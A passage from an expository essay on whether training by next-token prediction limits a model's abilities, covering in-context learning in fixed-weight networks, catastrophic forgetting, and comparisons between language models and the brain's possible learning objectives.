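A fixed rule can also fit lines to different datasets. For a line through the origin, the slope with the smallest squared error is the sum of x × y divided by the sum of x². For the points (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 5), that is 25 ÷ 14, or about 1.79, the slope that gradient descent approached in the first example. For the points (1, 3) and (2, 6), the same rule gives 15 ÷ 5 = 3.

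A learning method is a function that takes a set of examples and a new input and returns a prediction. If a network with fixed weights computes such a function, it can learn from any examples it receives as input.

### Networks that contain a learning method

In *Fixed-weight networks can learn*, Cotter and Conwell (1990) proved that recurrent networks, in which signals loop back, can learn with fixed weights. For most networks and learning methods then in use, some recurrent network with fixed weights can approximate the original network's behaviour as it learns. They demonstrated this by converting a network that learned by changing its weights into one that learned with its weights fixed. They concluded that a system can show learning behaviour without any changes in its synapses.

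In such a network, the fixed weights encode the learning method, and the looping signals hold what the network has learned so far. *Computing by Means of Physics-Based Optical Neural Networks* (2010) points out that even 35 mm film could hold the weights, since they never need to be rewritten. The fixed-weight network usually has to be larger than the one it replaces because it contains its own learning method. The proof relies on universal approximation, so it doesn't show how to find suitable weights.

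Gradient descent can find weights that let a network learn new functions without any further change to those weights. Hochreiter, Younger and Conwell (2001), in *Learning To Learn Using Gradient Descent*, trained recurrent networks on sequences of examples, each generated by a different function. At every step, the network received a new input and the correct answer to the previous one, and had to predict the answer to the new one. Because the function changed between sequences, the network couldn't do this well by storing a single function in its weights. To lower the loss across all the sequences, it had to work out each function from its examples.

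In the hardest experiment, the functions were quadratics in two variables with six random coefficients. A network with 5,373 weights learned to approximate any of them after only 35 examples. The researchers also tried several recurrent designs on a simpler task with yes-or-no functions, and only the long short-term memory network, which has special units for holding information, succeeded.

### A frozen network that learns from rewards

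In *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* (2018), Wang, Kurth-Nelson, Botvinick and colleagues at DeepMind trained a network to learn from rewards instead of correct answers. The network repeatedly chose between two options, each of which gave a reward with its own unknown probability. Its input included its last choice and the resulting reward. Reinforcement learning adjusted the weights over many such problems, each with new probabilities.

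The researchers then froze the weights and gave the network new problems. It tried both options and gradually settled on the better one, about as efficiently as standard algorithms for this kind of choice. When they had trained it on problems where the two probabilities always added up to 1, it found the better option faster, because a bad result from one option was evidence that the other was better. So the network had acquired a way of learning that suited its training problems and might do worse on other kinds.

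Wang and colleagues also used a task that the psychologist Harry Harlow had given to monkeys. A monkey chose between two unfamiliar objects, one of which hid food. The food stayed with the same object for six turns, and then two new objects appeared. After long practice, the monkeys needed only one turn with each new pair to learn which object hid the food. The frozen network, which received images of the objects, learned to do the same, though only 14 of 50 separately trained copies reached the highest level of performance.

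Wang and colleagues propose that the brain works similarly, with dopamine signals slowly adjusting the connections of the prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, over a long series of tasks. On this account, fast learning within a task happens in the region's activity and doesn't depend on further changes to its connections. DeepMind (2018) presents this as an answer to an old puzzle about how the prefrontal cortex adapts so quickly. The evidence comes from simulations that reproduce the general pattern of results from earlier experiments on people and animals, using a model that leaves out most of the anatomy. As a direct test, Wang and colleagues suggest disrupting dopamine signals while an animal first learns a task, which should keep it from learning to plan with knowledge of how the task works.

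### Gradient descent inside a single pass

A transformer can learn from examples in its prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. Attention gives each position direct access to the examples before it, so the transformer doesn't need looping signals to do this.

Suppose the prompt contains the points (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 5) and asks for the output at x = 4. A simple form of attention could score each example by multiplying its x by 4, then multiply each score by the example's y and add up the results. This gives 4 × 2 + 8 × 4 + 12 × 5 = 100. If the network's weights scale the sum by 0.05, the output is 5.

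Gradient descent gives the same answer. If the slope starts at 0 and the step fraction is 0.025, as in the first example, one step raises the slope to 1.25, so the prediction at x = 4 is 5. The two calculations always agree because they add up the same products in a different order. Two more steps bring the prediction to 6.5 and then 6.95, closer to the best line's 7.14. Each extra step needs another layer, so the number of layers limits how much fitting the network can do in a single pass.

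In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2022), von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues proved this equivalence for problems with any number of inputs. They also trained a one-layer network on random linear problems, and its predictions matched the results of a single gradient step almost perfectly. Deeper networks did better than plain gradient descent because they also corrected for the curvature of the loss. These networks used a simplified form of attention, and the researchers expected their findings to explain only a limited part of how larger transformers learn in context.

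In *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (2022), Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues trained full transformers on similar problems. Their 16-layer network agreed closely with least squares, the exact method for finding the best fit, and much less closely with a single gradient step. With other depths or noisier data, the networks matched other standard methods. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that transformers learn a method that uses the curvature of the loss throughout, and so isn't gradient descent.

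### Doubts about real language models

Networks trained only on regression problems may not work like models trained on ordinary text. In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) argue that the earlier results show only what some setting of the weights could do and don't establish what language models actually do. In a model the size of LLaMA-7B, the construction by von Oswald and colleagues would need more than 99.99% of the weights in certain matrices to be zero, but the real matrices have far fewer weights near zero.

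Shen and colleagues also tested whether the order of the examples matters. Ordinary gradient descent averages over all the examples, so their order doesn't affect the result. LLaMA-7B's answers on a news-sorting task changed when the same eight examples were reordered. This doesn't rule out versions of gradient descent that take the examples one at a time, but the researchers measured some of those too and again found differences. Their results count against the idea that in-context learning is a form of gradient descent, but they don't cast doubt on the ability itself.

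In *Learning without training*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues at Google (2025) prove that, whatever the task, context affects a transformer layer's output in the same way as a particular change to the weights the layer applies after attention. In a simplified example with single numbers, attention might produce 2 without the context and 2.5 with it. If the next weight is 3, the layer computes 3 × 2.5 = 7.5 with the context. Without the context, a weight of 3.75 would give the same result, since 3.75 × 2 = 7.5, so the context acts like adding 0.75 to the weight.

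The stored weights don't actually change, and the equivalent change differs from token to token. The result shows only that a layer with fixed weights can behave as if it had different ones. It also holds for untrained networks with random weights, so it isn't evidence that a model learns anything useful from its context. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the result to more parts of the transformer but leaves models trained on language to future work.

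### Recognising a task or learning a new one

A sceptic could reply that a model with fixed weights only recognises tasks it saw in training. Suppose a model was trained on rolls from two dice, a fair one and one that lands on six half the time. After three sixes in a row, the odds favour the second die by 27 to 1, so the model can adapt its predictions quickly. But if it can only average the predictions for these two dice, no amount of context will make it put the chance of a six above one half, even when the rolls come from a new die that lands on six nine times in ten.

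Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, trained small transformers on rolls from a set of biased dice and found that one model can use both methods. For familiar dice, it combined the known dice's predictions, weighting each die by how well it fitted the rolls. For unfamiliar dice, it could use the frequencies in the rolls themselves. The numbers involved in this second method occupied a nearly separate part of the model's internal state, and the method appeared only when the training data contained enough different dice. So the sceptic's reply is right about only some trained networks, depending partly on how varied their training data was.

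How large language models do this is unsettled. *When Context Sticks* (2026) cites a comparison by Yin and Steinhardt in which larger models relied mainly on attention heads (separate attention units within a layer) that carry a compact code for the task. Another kind, the induction head, finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. Induction heads may be precursors of the first kind during training. *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators* (2026) lists both kinds of head, Bayesian inference and gradient descent among the current explanations.

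### What fixed weights cost

Learning in context is limited by the context's maximum length, because the model cannot use anything outside it. Someone who reads and hears 50,000 words each working day takes in over six million in six months. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel notes in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* that video uses up the context much faster than text.

A model also doesn't automatically carry over what it works out in one conversation to the next. It may spend hours finding out why a company's software keeps crashing, then have to start again the next day unless someone has saved notes. Notes work well for facts. Lin reports that PaperQA2, a system that finds and reads scientific papers, answered expert questions with 85.2% precision, compared with 73.8% for researchers who had the internet and up to a week. Notes work less well for skills, because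 a page of chess advice can't replace the changes that training on millions of games makes to a network's weights.

Developers could let the weights keep changing, but new training tends to destroy old knowledge. If the fitted line is trained further on only two new points, (1, 3) and (2, 6), its slope rises from 1.79 to 3, and its squared error on the original three points rises from about 0.36 to 21. A large network has room for both the old and new facts, but the loss on the new examples doesn't penalise it for forgetting the old ones. *Teaching AI to learn*, from the news site Transformer, reports that researchers first saw this "catastrophic forgetting" in tiny models more than 35 years ago and that it still happens in large ones.

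IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* describes the main remedies for forgetting. Developers can mix old examples with new ones, protect the weights that matter most for earlier tasks, or add capacity for each skill. Google's Nested Learning lets some parts of a network change quickly and others slowly. A prototype did better than a standard transformer on several language tests, but Gabe Goodhart of IBM says the results don't solve forgetting. Goodhart also sees an advantage in fixed weights, because a model that worked yesterday should work today. Tests done before release are less informative if the model then changes with every user.

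### Learning on the job

Richard Sutton, who shared a Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, thinks a system that doesn't learn from its own experience is seriously limited. In a 2025 interview with Patel, he argued that a model trained on text learns what people would say, not what will happen when it acts, and that it doesn't adjust when its predictions turn out to be wrong. Reinforcement learning before release answers part of this objection, since the model learns from the results of its own attempts, but that learning stops when people start using the model.

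Patel's essay adds a practical reason to want models to keep learning after deployment. Developers can give a thousand copies of a model the same programming problem and let each practise on its own copy of the code. They can't have a thousand copies practise buying things on Amazon's website, because Amazon would block them, and imitation websites take a lot of work to build. For jobs that are hard to simulate, the best training data may come from doing the jobs themselves, and Patel complains that AI companies throw these data away.

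The essay also gives the optimists' reply. By Patel's estimate, models in training learn about a millionth as much from each example as people do, but developers can train a model once and use it in billions of conversations. The optimists therefore focus on how well a model learns within a session, which has been improving. If a context could hold six months of work, the model might not need to change its weights to learn a job. This reply assumes that a model can learn as much from a very long context as it would from training, which a larger context alone doesn't guarantee. Developers can also train the next version on records of past conversations, so experience can eventually change the weights, though not while the model is working.

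Researchers disagree about how hard the problem is. Transformer reports that OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever shares Patel's view that it is a major obstacle. Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei said there was evidence it is easier than it looks, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfactory solution in 2026. Lin's paper from that year still describes current models as lacking persistent learning during use.

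### The comparison with amnesia

People with anterograde amnesia form few new lasting memories but can still reason. In the best-known case, Henry Molaison had a 1953 operation for epilepsy that removed much of his hippocampus, a part of the brain essential for storing new memories. He could hold a conversation and did well on intelligence tests, but soon forgot people he had just met. He was severely disabled and needed care for the rest of his life. His case suggests that a system can solve a problem in front of it without being able to learn permanently from the experience, but that this inability can matter a great deal over months and years.

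The comparison fails because Molaison's memory was better than a deployed model's in some ways and worse in others. He could still learn some skills, and over several days he got better at tracing a star that he could see only in a mirror, though he didn't remember having practised. Practice could still change his brain, but a deployed model's weights are fixed, so it can't improve this way. However, he lost track of new information as soon as something distracted him, while a model can keep the exact text of a whole book in its context and use any part of it. He could also draw on decades of his own life from before the operation, whereas a language model's lasting knowledge comes mostly from what people wrote.

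## The comparison with human brains and their unknown objectives

Many people who reject the argument reply that the human brain may be minimising something too. Nobody knows what that quantity is, but nobody thinks people are incapable because of it. Written out, this parity argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Training shaped a base model by a simple standard, which is how well it predicts the next token.
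2. Some process also shaped human brains by a simple standard.
3. People nevertheless have a very wide range of abilities.
4. Therefore a simple standard can produce a system with a wide range of abilities.

The conclusion contradicts an assumption that sceptics often leave unstated, that a simple objective can produce only simple abilities. A single counterexample is enough to refute that assumption. Hardly anyone disputes the first and third premises, so whether the parity argument succeeds depends mainly on the second. Some supporters defend that premise by appealing to evolution, and others by appealing to how the brain learns.

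### Evolution and learning

Hussain and colleagues use the evolutionary version of the comparison. They call arguments of the form "it's just a next-token predictor" examples of "Justaism", and reply that by the same reasoning people are "just next-child producers".

Natural selection applies a simple standard, reproductive success. If the carriers of a gene variant leave 1% more offspring than everyone else in each generation, the variant can spread from 1% of a population to half of it in about 460 generations, whatever its other effects. This process doesn't reward algebra as such, but it produced brains that can learn algebra. The evolutionary version of the comparison also avoids most disputes in neuroscience, because it doesn't require the brain itself to minimise anything.

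Hussain and colleagues accept that human evolution and pretraining differ. The environment in which people evolved may have been richer than online text, and competition for resources may have favoured intermediate goals that call for thought. But they think a network could acquire something similar from text, because the people who wrote it had goals, and modelling those goals helps predict what they wrote. They also say that anyone who reduces a language model to its pretraining objective should explain why the same reduction doesn't apply to people.

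The blogger Scott Alexander thinks the debate confuses two levels of optimisation. In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), he compares the companies that design AI models to evolution, and next-token prediction to the way a brain learns during its lifetime.

| Level | In people | In a base model |
|---|---|---|
| What designs the learner | Evolution, which favours genes that spread | AI companies, which favour designs that make money |
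| How experience changes the learner | Learning that lowers the error in predicting the senses, if Alexander is right | Gradient descent that lowers the error in predicting the next token |
| What the finished system does | Ordinary steps of arithmetic, such as carrying the one | Whatever methods training has produced |

The second level was necessary because genes can't store everything a person has to know. The human genome has about 3.1 billion letters, which hold about 6.2 billion bits of information, while a brain has more than 100 trillion connections between its cells. The genome therefore holds less than one bit for every 16,000 connections. Genes can specify a general plan and some ways of learning, but not the words of a person's native language.

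By this scheme, calling humans "next-child producers" compares different levels, because evolution designed the human learner, while next-token training is how a model learns. Alexander calls the comparison with reproduction "slightly off" for this reason, but keeps it because it is easier to explain. The mismatch doesn't make the sceptic's assumption correct, because that assumption doesn't distinguish between levels. It does matter for the further prediction that next-token training will produce human abilities, because evolution had already built a capable learner before any person began to learn. The levels can also blur in AI. Slow training gave the recurrent network of Wang and colleagues a fast way of learning that worked while its weights were frozen.

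The standard that shaped a system at one level also needn't appear in what the system does at another. Alexander gives the example of a monk who takes a vow of celibacy, using a brain that evolution shaped for reproduction. Someone working on a maths problem isn't thinking about reproduction either, and Alexander says they aren't thinking about prediction. In his account, which he admits is oversimplified, a child learns addition partly because only addition correctly predicts what the teacher will say after "three plus three is", but a child who has learned it just adds.

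The learning version of the parity argument matches next-token training more closely than the evolutionary version does, but its second premise is much less secure. That premise depends on how brains learn, and neuroscientists have not agreed on this.

### Everything minimises something

If the objective can be anything, it is trivially true that the brain minimises something. We can define a loss that is 0 for exactly what a person did this morning and 1 for anything else, and that person achieved the lowest possible loss. We can define a loss in the same way for a brick lying on the ground or a broken calculator that answers 5 to every sum, and each would also achieve the lowest possible loss.

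A loss like this explains nothing, because nobody can write it down until the behaviour has happened. If the person had stayed in bed, someone could have defined another loss that fitted just as well. Philosophers have found a similar problem with the claim that the brain computes. In a note to *How etiology does, and how it should, shape modeling choices in neuroscience*, the philosopher of neuroscience Lotem Elber-Dorozko mentions that any physical system can count as running any computation if there are no restrictions on how the system's states may correspond to the computation's steps.

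A claim about the brain's objective is informative only if it names the objective in advance and explains how learning changes the brain. One claim that meets this standard is that the brain adjusts its commands to the arm to reduce the distance by which the hand misses an object. If so, people who put on glasses that shift their view to the right should reach too far to the right at first, improve with practice, and reach too far to the left when they take the glasses off. Experiments have found this pattern. The result supports an objective for one kind of movement, but not for the brain as a whole.

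People who use the parity argument often don't name the objective and say only that the brain may be minimising something we don't know about. Stated that way, the argument's second premise is as true of a brick as of a brain, so it can't show that brains and AI models came about in similar ways.

The argument works better as a hypothetical. Suppose neuroscientists discovered that all learning in the brain minimises one simple quantity. Nobody would conclude that people can't do algebra, because we have seen them do it. So even someone who doubts that the brain has an objective can accept that having one wouldn't imply narrow abilities. But we have a great deal of direct evidence of what people can do. When a system is new and almost untested, its objective could still be a reasonable clue to its abilities, and a sceptic may fairly point out that most things people have fitted to data, such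 as spam filters, have narrow abilities.

### Prediction error and free energy

The best-known candidate for the brain's objective is minimizing prediction error. Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard published an influential model of this kind for vision in 1999. *Language Processing as Cue Integration* explains that in this model, higher areas of the visual system send predictions down to lower areas, which send back only the difference between the prediction and the actual signal.

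An example with single numbers shows how this works. Suppose a higher area has an activity of 4 and its downward connection has a strength of 2, so the prediction is 4 × 2 = 8. If the signal from the eye is 10, the error is 2. The higher area then raises its activity to, say, 4.4, which brings the prediction to 8.8 and the error down to 1.2. A few more rounds bring the activity close to 5 and the error close to zero. This all happens while the person looks at a single image. Learning is the slower change in the connection's strength over many images, in the direction that would have made the errors smaller.

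Rao and Ballard trained their model on photographs of natural scenes. Some of its simulated cells learned to respond strongly to a short line but weakly to a longer one that extended into the surrounding area, as many cells in the visual cortex do. In the model, this happens because lines in photographs usually continue, so a long line can be predicted well from its surroundings, leaving little error for the cells to signal. The result is a success for the model, since nobody had built the effect in, but it isn't decisive, because cells that inhibit their neighbours can produce a similar effect without predicting anything.

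The neuroscientist Karl Friston proposed a far more general objective. His free-energy principle holds that living things act and perceive in ways that keep a quantity called free energy low:

free energy = surprise + the gap between the brain's beliefs and the best possible beliefs

Surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability that the organism's internal model assigns to its sensory input. A language model's loss scores each token the same way, apart from the base of the logarithm, which is one reason the comparison with next-token prediction is appealing. The gap can't be negative, so free energy is never lower than surprise. An organism can reduce free energy by changing its beliefs or by acting so that its senses receive what it expected.

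Critics of the free energy principle ask why animals don't find a dark, silent room and stay there, since nothing in it would surprise them. Friston and his supporters reply that an animal's model includes the expectation of being fed and warm, so starving in the dark would be very surprising. The reply works, but the expectations then explain the behaviour, rather than the principle. If a theorist may credit an animal with whatever expectations fit its behaviour, the theory comes close to the loss that is 0 whatever the system does. Friston accepts that the principle can't be falsified and compares it to general principles in physics. Scientists can test particular models built with it, and anyone who bases a parity argument on free energy needs one of those models.

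### Many objectives, or none in particular

The brain may also have many objectives. In 2016 Adam Marblestone, Greg Wayne and Konrad Kording proposed that it optimises many losses, which differ between regions and change as a person grows up. For example, an infant's brain might begin with a crude built-in signal that favours anything resembling a face. This would give it enough examples of faces to start learning to tell them apart, and recognising individual people could then help it learn social skills. Such a brain may have no single quantity that falls as it learns, because a change that lowers one loss can raise another.

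Their proposal is a research programme more than an established result. If it is right, it weakens the learning version of the parity argument. A sceptic could say that people owe their wide abilities to a carefully timed series of objectives, which evolution took hundreds of millions of years to arrange, while a base model has only one. But that single objective covers many tasks, since predicting text sometimes requires adding numbers or counting the characters in a line. We don't yet know whether that variety can replace a series of built-in objectives, and the fact that brains have objectives doesn't settle the question.

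Uri Hasson, Samuel Nastase and Ariel Goldstein care more about how the brain meets its objective than about what that objective is. In a passage that Elber-Dorozko quotes, they write that brains and artificial networks both "blindly fit the task-relevant structure of the world", much as natural selection fits organisms to their surroundings. They call this "direct fit".

In a simple demonstration of this idea, a network with about 180,600 weights learns from 10,000 points on a wave, all with x between −5 and 5. It predicts new points in that range almost perfectly but fails badly on points further out, so it hasn't learned the formula for the wave. When the training points cover −15 to 15, the network does well over the whole range, even if the curve outside the original range is irregular and has no simple formula. On the direct-fit view, much of perception works like this. People recognise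 the kinds of faces they have often seen better than kinds they have seldom seen, and a network trained on a narrow set of faces has the same weakness.

If this view is correct, the brain is a function approximator in a much stricter sense than that in which every physical system computes a function. That would make it a good counterexample to the claim that fitted systems can't do much. But direct fit is meant to explain automatic skills such as recognising faces and following speech. Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein think people also find explicit rules that hold far outside their experience, as in mathematics, and leave open how a fitted brain does this. A sceptic could therefore accept direct fit for perception and still hold that mathematics depends on something more.

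### Language models and brain recordings

Some neuroscientists have looked for evidence of a shared objective by comparing language models with recordings of human brain activity. *The neural architecture of language* (Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues, 2021) compared 43 models with three sets of recordings. People read sentences in two of the sets and listened to stories of about five minutes in the third.

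The researchers gave each model the same text and recorded its internal numbers. They used part of the text to find the weighted sum of those numbers that best matched the activity at each place in the brain, and tested the match on the rest. Brain recordings are noisy, so even a perfect model couldn't predict them exactly. To account for this, they divided each model's result by an estimate of the best result the noise allows.

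GPT2-xl, a version of GPT-2, scored close to 100% on both sets of reading data and 32% on the stories. A score of 100% means predicting as much of the recorded brain activity as the researchers estimated anyone could. For the reading data, that was a small part of the activity. The best possible correlation between prediction and recording was an estimated 0.32 for one set and 0.17 for the other.

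Models that predicted the next word better also tended to match the brain better, with a correlation of 0.44, but better performance on other language tasks was not associated with a better match. Schrimpf and colleagues took this as strong evidence that the brain's language system is optimised for prediction. They also found that untrained models with random weights matched the brain well above chance, so part of the match comes from a network's design rather than its objective.

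Goldstein, Zada and colleagues (2022), in *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models*, looked for prediction more directly. They first asked 50 people to go through the transcript of a 30-minute podcast and guess each of its 5,113 words from the words before it. On average, 28% of the guesses were right, whereas always guessing "the" would have been right 6% of the time. The words that were easy for people to predict were mostly also easy for GPT-2 to predict, with a correlation of 0.79.

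Nine epilepsy patients with electrodes in their brains then listened to the podcast without being told to guess. Of the 1,339 electrodes, 160 in the left half of the brain responded reliably to individual words. Goldstein and colleagues represented each word by a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. They could use a word's list to predict the activity that these electrodes recorded up to 800 milliseconds before the word began. When GPT-2's best guess was wrong, the activity before the word matched the guess, and the activity afterwards matched the word the patients heard. The researchers concluded that the brain, like a language model, constantly predicts the next word.

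### Other explanations of the match

Antonello and Huth (2024), in *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*, showed that results like those of Schrimpf and colleagues don't point to prediction in particular. They took 97 internal representations from language-processing models and measured how well each matched brain scans of five people who listened to hours of podcasts. They then compared this match with three other measures.

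| What the internal numbers are good for | Correlation with the match to the brain |
|---|---|
| Predicting the next word | 0.847 |
| Reproducing the internal numbers of the other language programs | 0.864 |
| Reproducing the internal numbers of an English-to-German translator | 0.780 |

Antonello and Huth think a common cause explains all three correlations. Many language tasks require similar information about grammar and meaning, so a program that has learned this information will do well at the tasks and also resemble a brain that uses it. If the first correlation showed that the brain's objective is to predict words, the third would suggest that its objective is to translate English into German, but none of the five people spoke fluent German.

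They also compared the layers of the small version of GPT-2. Its last layer is the best at predicting the next word, so if the brain represents such predictions, that layer should explain some brain activity that earlier layers don't. It explained nothing beyond what the ninth of the twelve layers did. Antonello and Huth stress that none of this is evidence against predictive coding, since brain scans may be too slow and coarse to show the predictions, and the brain may predict ideas instead of words. But they find predictive coding too vague a theory if it means only that prediction somehow helps to form the language system.

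The activity before a word has another explanation. In English, "Sherlock" often comes just before "Holmes", so a statistical program can learn to predict the brain's response to "Sherlock" from the list of numbers for "Holmes", even if the listener isn't expecting "Holmes". In *Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding* (2026), Schönmann, Szewczyk and colleagues tested this by replacing the brain recordings with the sound of the speech. The same analysis found "predictions" in the sound before each word began, even though a sound recording can't expect anything. In natural speech, these were stronger for words that were easy to guess, as in the brain. Leaving out repeated pairs of words did not remove the effect.

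Researchers got a similar result when they compared listeners' brain activity just before and just after a word. The two should resemble each other if listeners called up the word before hearing it, but the researchers found no stable overlap.

Other evidence for prediction remains. People read predictable words faster, and their brains respond more strongly to a surprising word about 400 milliseconds after it begins. Some researchers think this happens because surprising words are harder to fit into the sentence, not because the brain had predicted different ones. *Evidence of a predictive coding hierarchy in the human brain* (Caucheteux, Gramfort and King, 2023) uses scans of 304 people to argue that the brain predicts over several timescales at once, but Antonello and Huth had already questioned an earlier report of that work for the same reasons as the other studies. In *Does the brain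 really know what word is coming next?* (2026), Antonello writes that such studies are correlational and calls for experiments that test causes.

The learning version of the parity argument requires that errors in prediction change the brain's connections so as to reduce later errors. Even clear proof that listeners predict words wouldn't show this, just as a weather forecaster's daily predictions don't show how the forecaster's brain learned to make them. Antonello and Huth say that a brain circuit that encodes prediction as an objective of language learning would be strong evidence, but nobody has found one for language.

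### Abilities that nothing optimised

Elber-Dorozko warns more generally that many of the brain's abilities don't have an optimising process of their own. She imagines a scientist who sees a light bulb for the first time, notices that it gives off heat, and builds a radiator as a model of it. Both get hot when connected to electricity, so their behaviour will correlate. But the radiator is a poor guide to how the bulb works, because the bulb's heat is a side effect of a design for producing light.

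Similarly, playing chess did not help our ancestors have more children, so people must play it with abilities that evolved and developed for other purposes. A program built only for chess will probably work differently. The best design for moving through water likewise looks like a fish, but people have to swim with a body that can also walk.

Elber-Dorozko acknowledges that practice optimises a chess player's skill to some extent, but it works on perception and memory that the player already had. She therefore objects to treating a network that does a task well as a model of how the brain does it, even when the two correlate. In a well-known study, researchers applied the usual methods of neuroscience to a simple computer chip that ran three video games. They found a transistor that seemed to be specific to Donkey Kong, although no part of the chip has that function.

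This warning counts against the assumption that each human skill minimises its own loss, but it also weakens the claim that a network can't do something because nobody trained it to. People play chess and solve equations although evolution never selected for either, so a process can produce abilities that its criterion for success doesn't include. Neither this argument nor correlations with brain activity can show whether next-token prediction has produced a particular ability.

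### Differences that might matter

A sceptic can accept that brains and networks both came from simple standards but still argue that their differences matter more. Some do imply limits, though usually narrower ones than people suppose.

People learn by acting. Suppose that in every record, a lamp was on whenever a fan was running. You couldn't tell from the records whether one switch controls both or the fan's owner just likes light, but anyone in the room could find out by pressing the switch. A base model learns from a fixed record and can't run such a test. However, much of what people write describes the results of such tests, and reinforcement learning lets a model try things for itself. So a lack of action limits what a model can learn about matters that nobody has tested or written down. It is also a serious obstacle to learning physical skills such as riding a bicycle, which people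 can't put fully into words, but not obviously to learning algebra. Some people who have been almost unable to move since birth have learned language and become writers, though they could still see, hear and get responses from others.

Brains also keep changing throughout life, but a deployed model's weights are fixed. This limits the model in skills that take months to build, but not in tasks that fit within a single context.

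A child has hunger, pain and curiosity before it has learned much about the world. A base model has no similar drives, and will continue a shopping list as readily as a proof. On Harding and Sharadin's account of capability, a missing drive affects whether a model attempts a task, not whether it could succeed. Drives do matter for learning, because a curious child looks for experiences that teach it something. Developers choose a model's experiences when they select its data and rewards. A bad selection can leave the model without a skill, but the fault is then in the selection, which developers can correct.

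A child hears several million words a year, while GPT-3 was trained on 570 gigabytes of text, or roughly 100 billion words. A child who hears five million words a year would need about 20,000 years to hear that many. The comparison is slightly unfair to the network, because the child also sees, touches and moves, and starts with a brain shaped by evolution. Even so, the gap suggests that people learn much more from each word. This supports the claim that a network's capabilities are limited in fields where examples are scarce and nobody can generate more, such as the symptoms of a very rare disease. Where text is plentiful, the network needs far more of it than a person does but may still learn the task.

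What a model learns also depends on the kind of data it is trained on. People rarely write down what everyone can see, so a model trained on text alone may know little about, for example, how a wet towel hangs over a chair. Developers can add pictures, video and sound, which makes this a limit of particular training sets and not of systems that minimise a loss.

### Bacteria are next-child producers too

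The evolutionary version of the comparison is enough to show that a simple objective doesn't imply limited abilities. It doesn't depend on predictive coding or any other theory of learning, because both selection for reproduction and human abilities are well established.

The comparison with brains doesn't show that language models have those abilities. Natural selection applied the same standard to bacteria as to humans, and bacteria can't do algebra. Gradient descent can likewise produce both GPT-3 and a line fitted to three points. We can therefore infer very little about what a system can do from the standard used to shape it. This is equally a problem for enthusiasts and sceptics who argue that a model is or isn't intelligent because it was trained to predict.

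The comparison also doesn't answer arguments for a limit that rest on something other than the objective. For example, a transformer's number of layers likely limits its ability to track five cups in a single pass, however similar its training may be to a child's education. If a model keeps failing at a task under every reasonable prompt, the fact that people also came from a simple process is no reason to expect the model to succeed.
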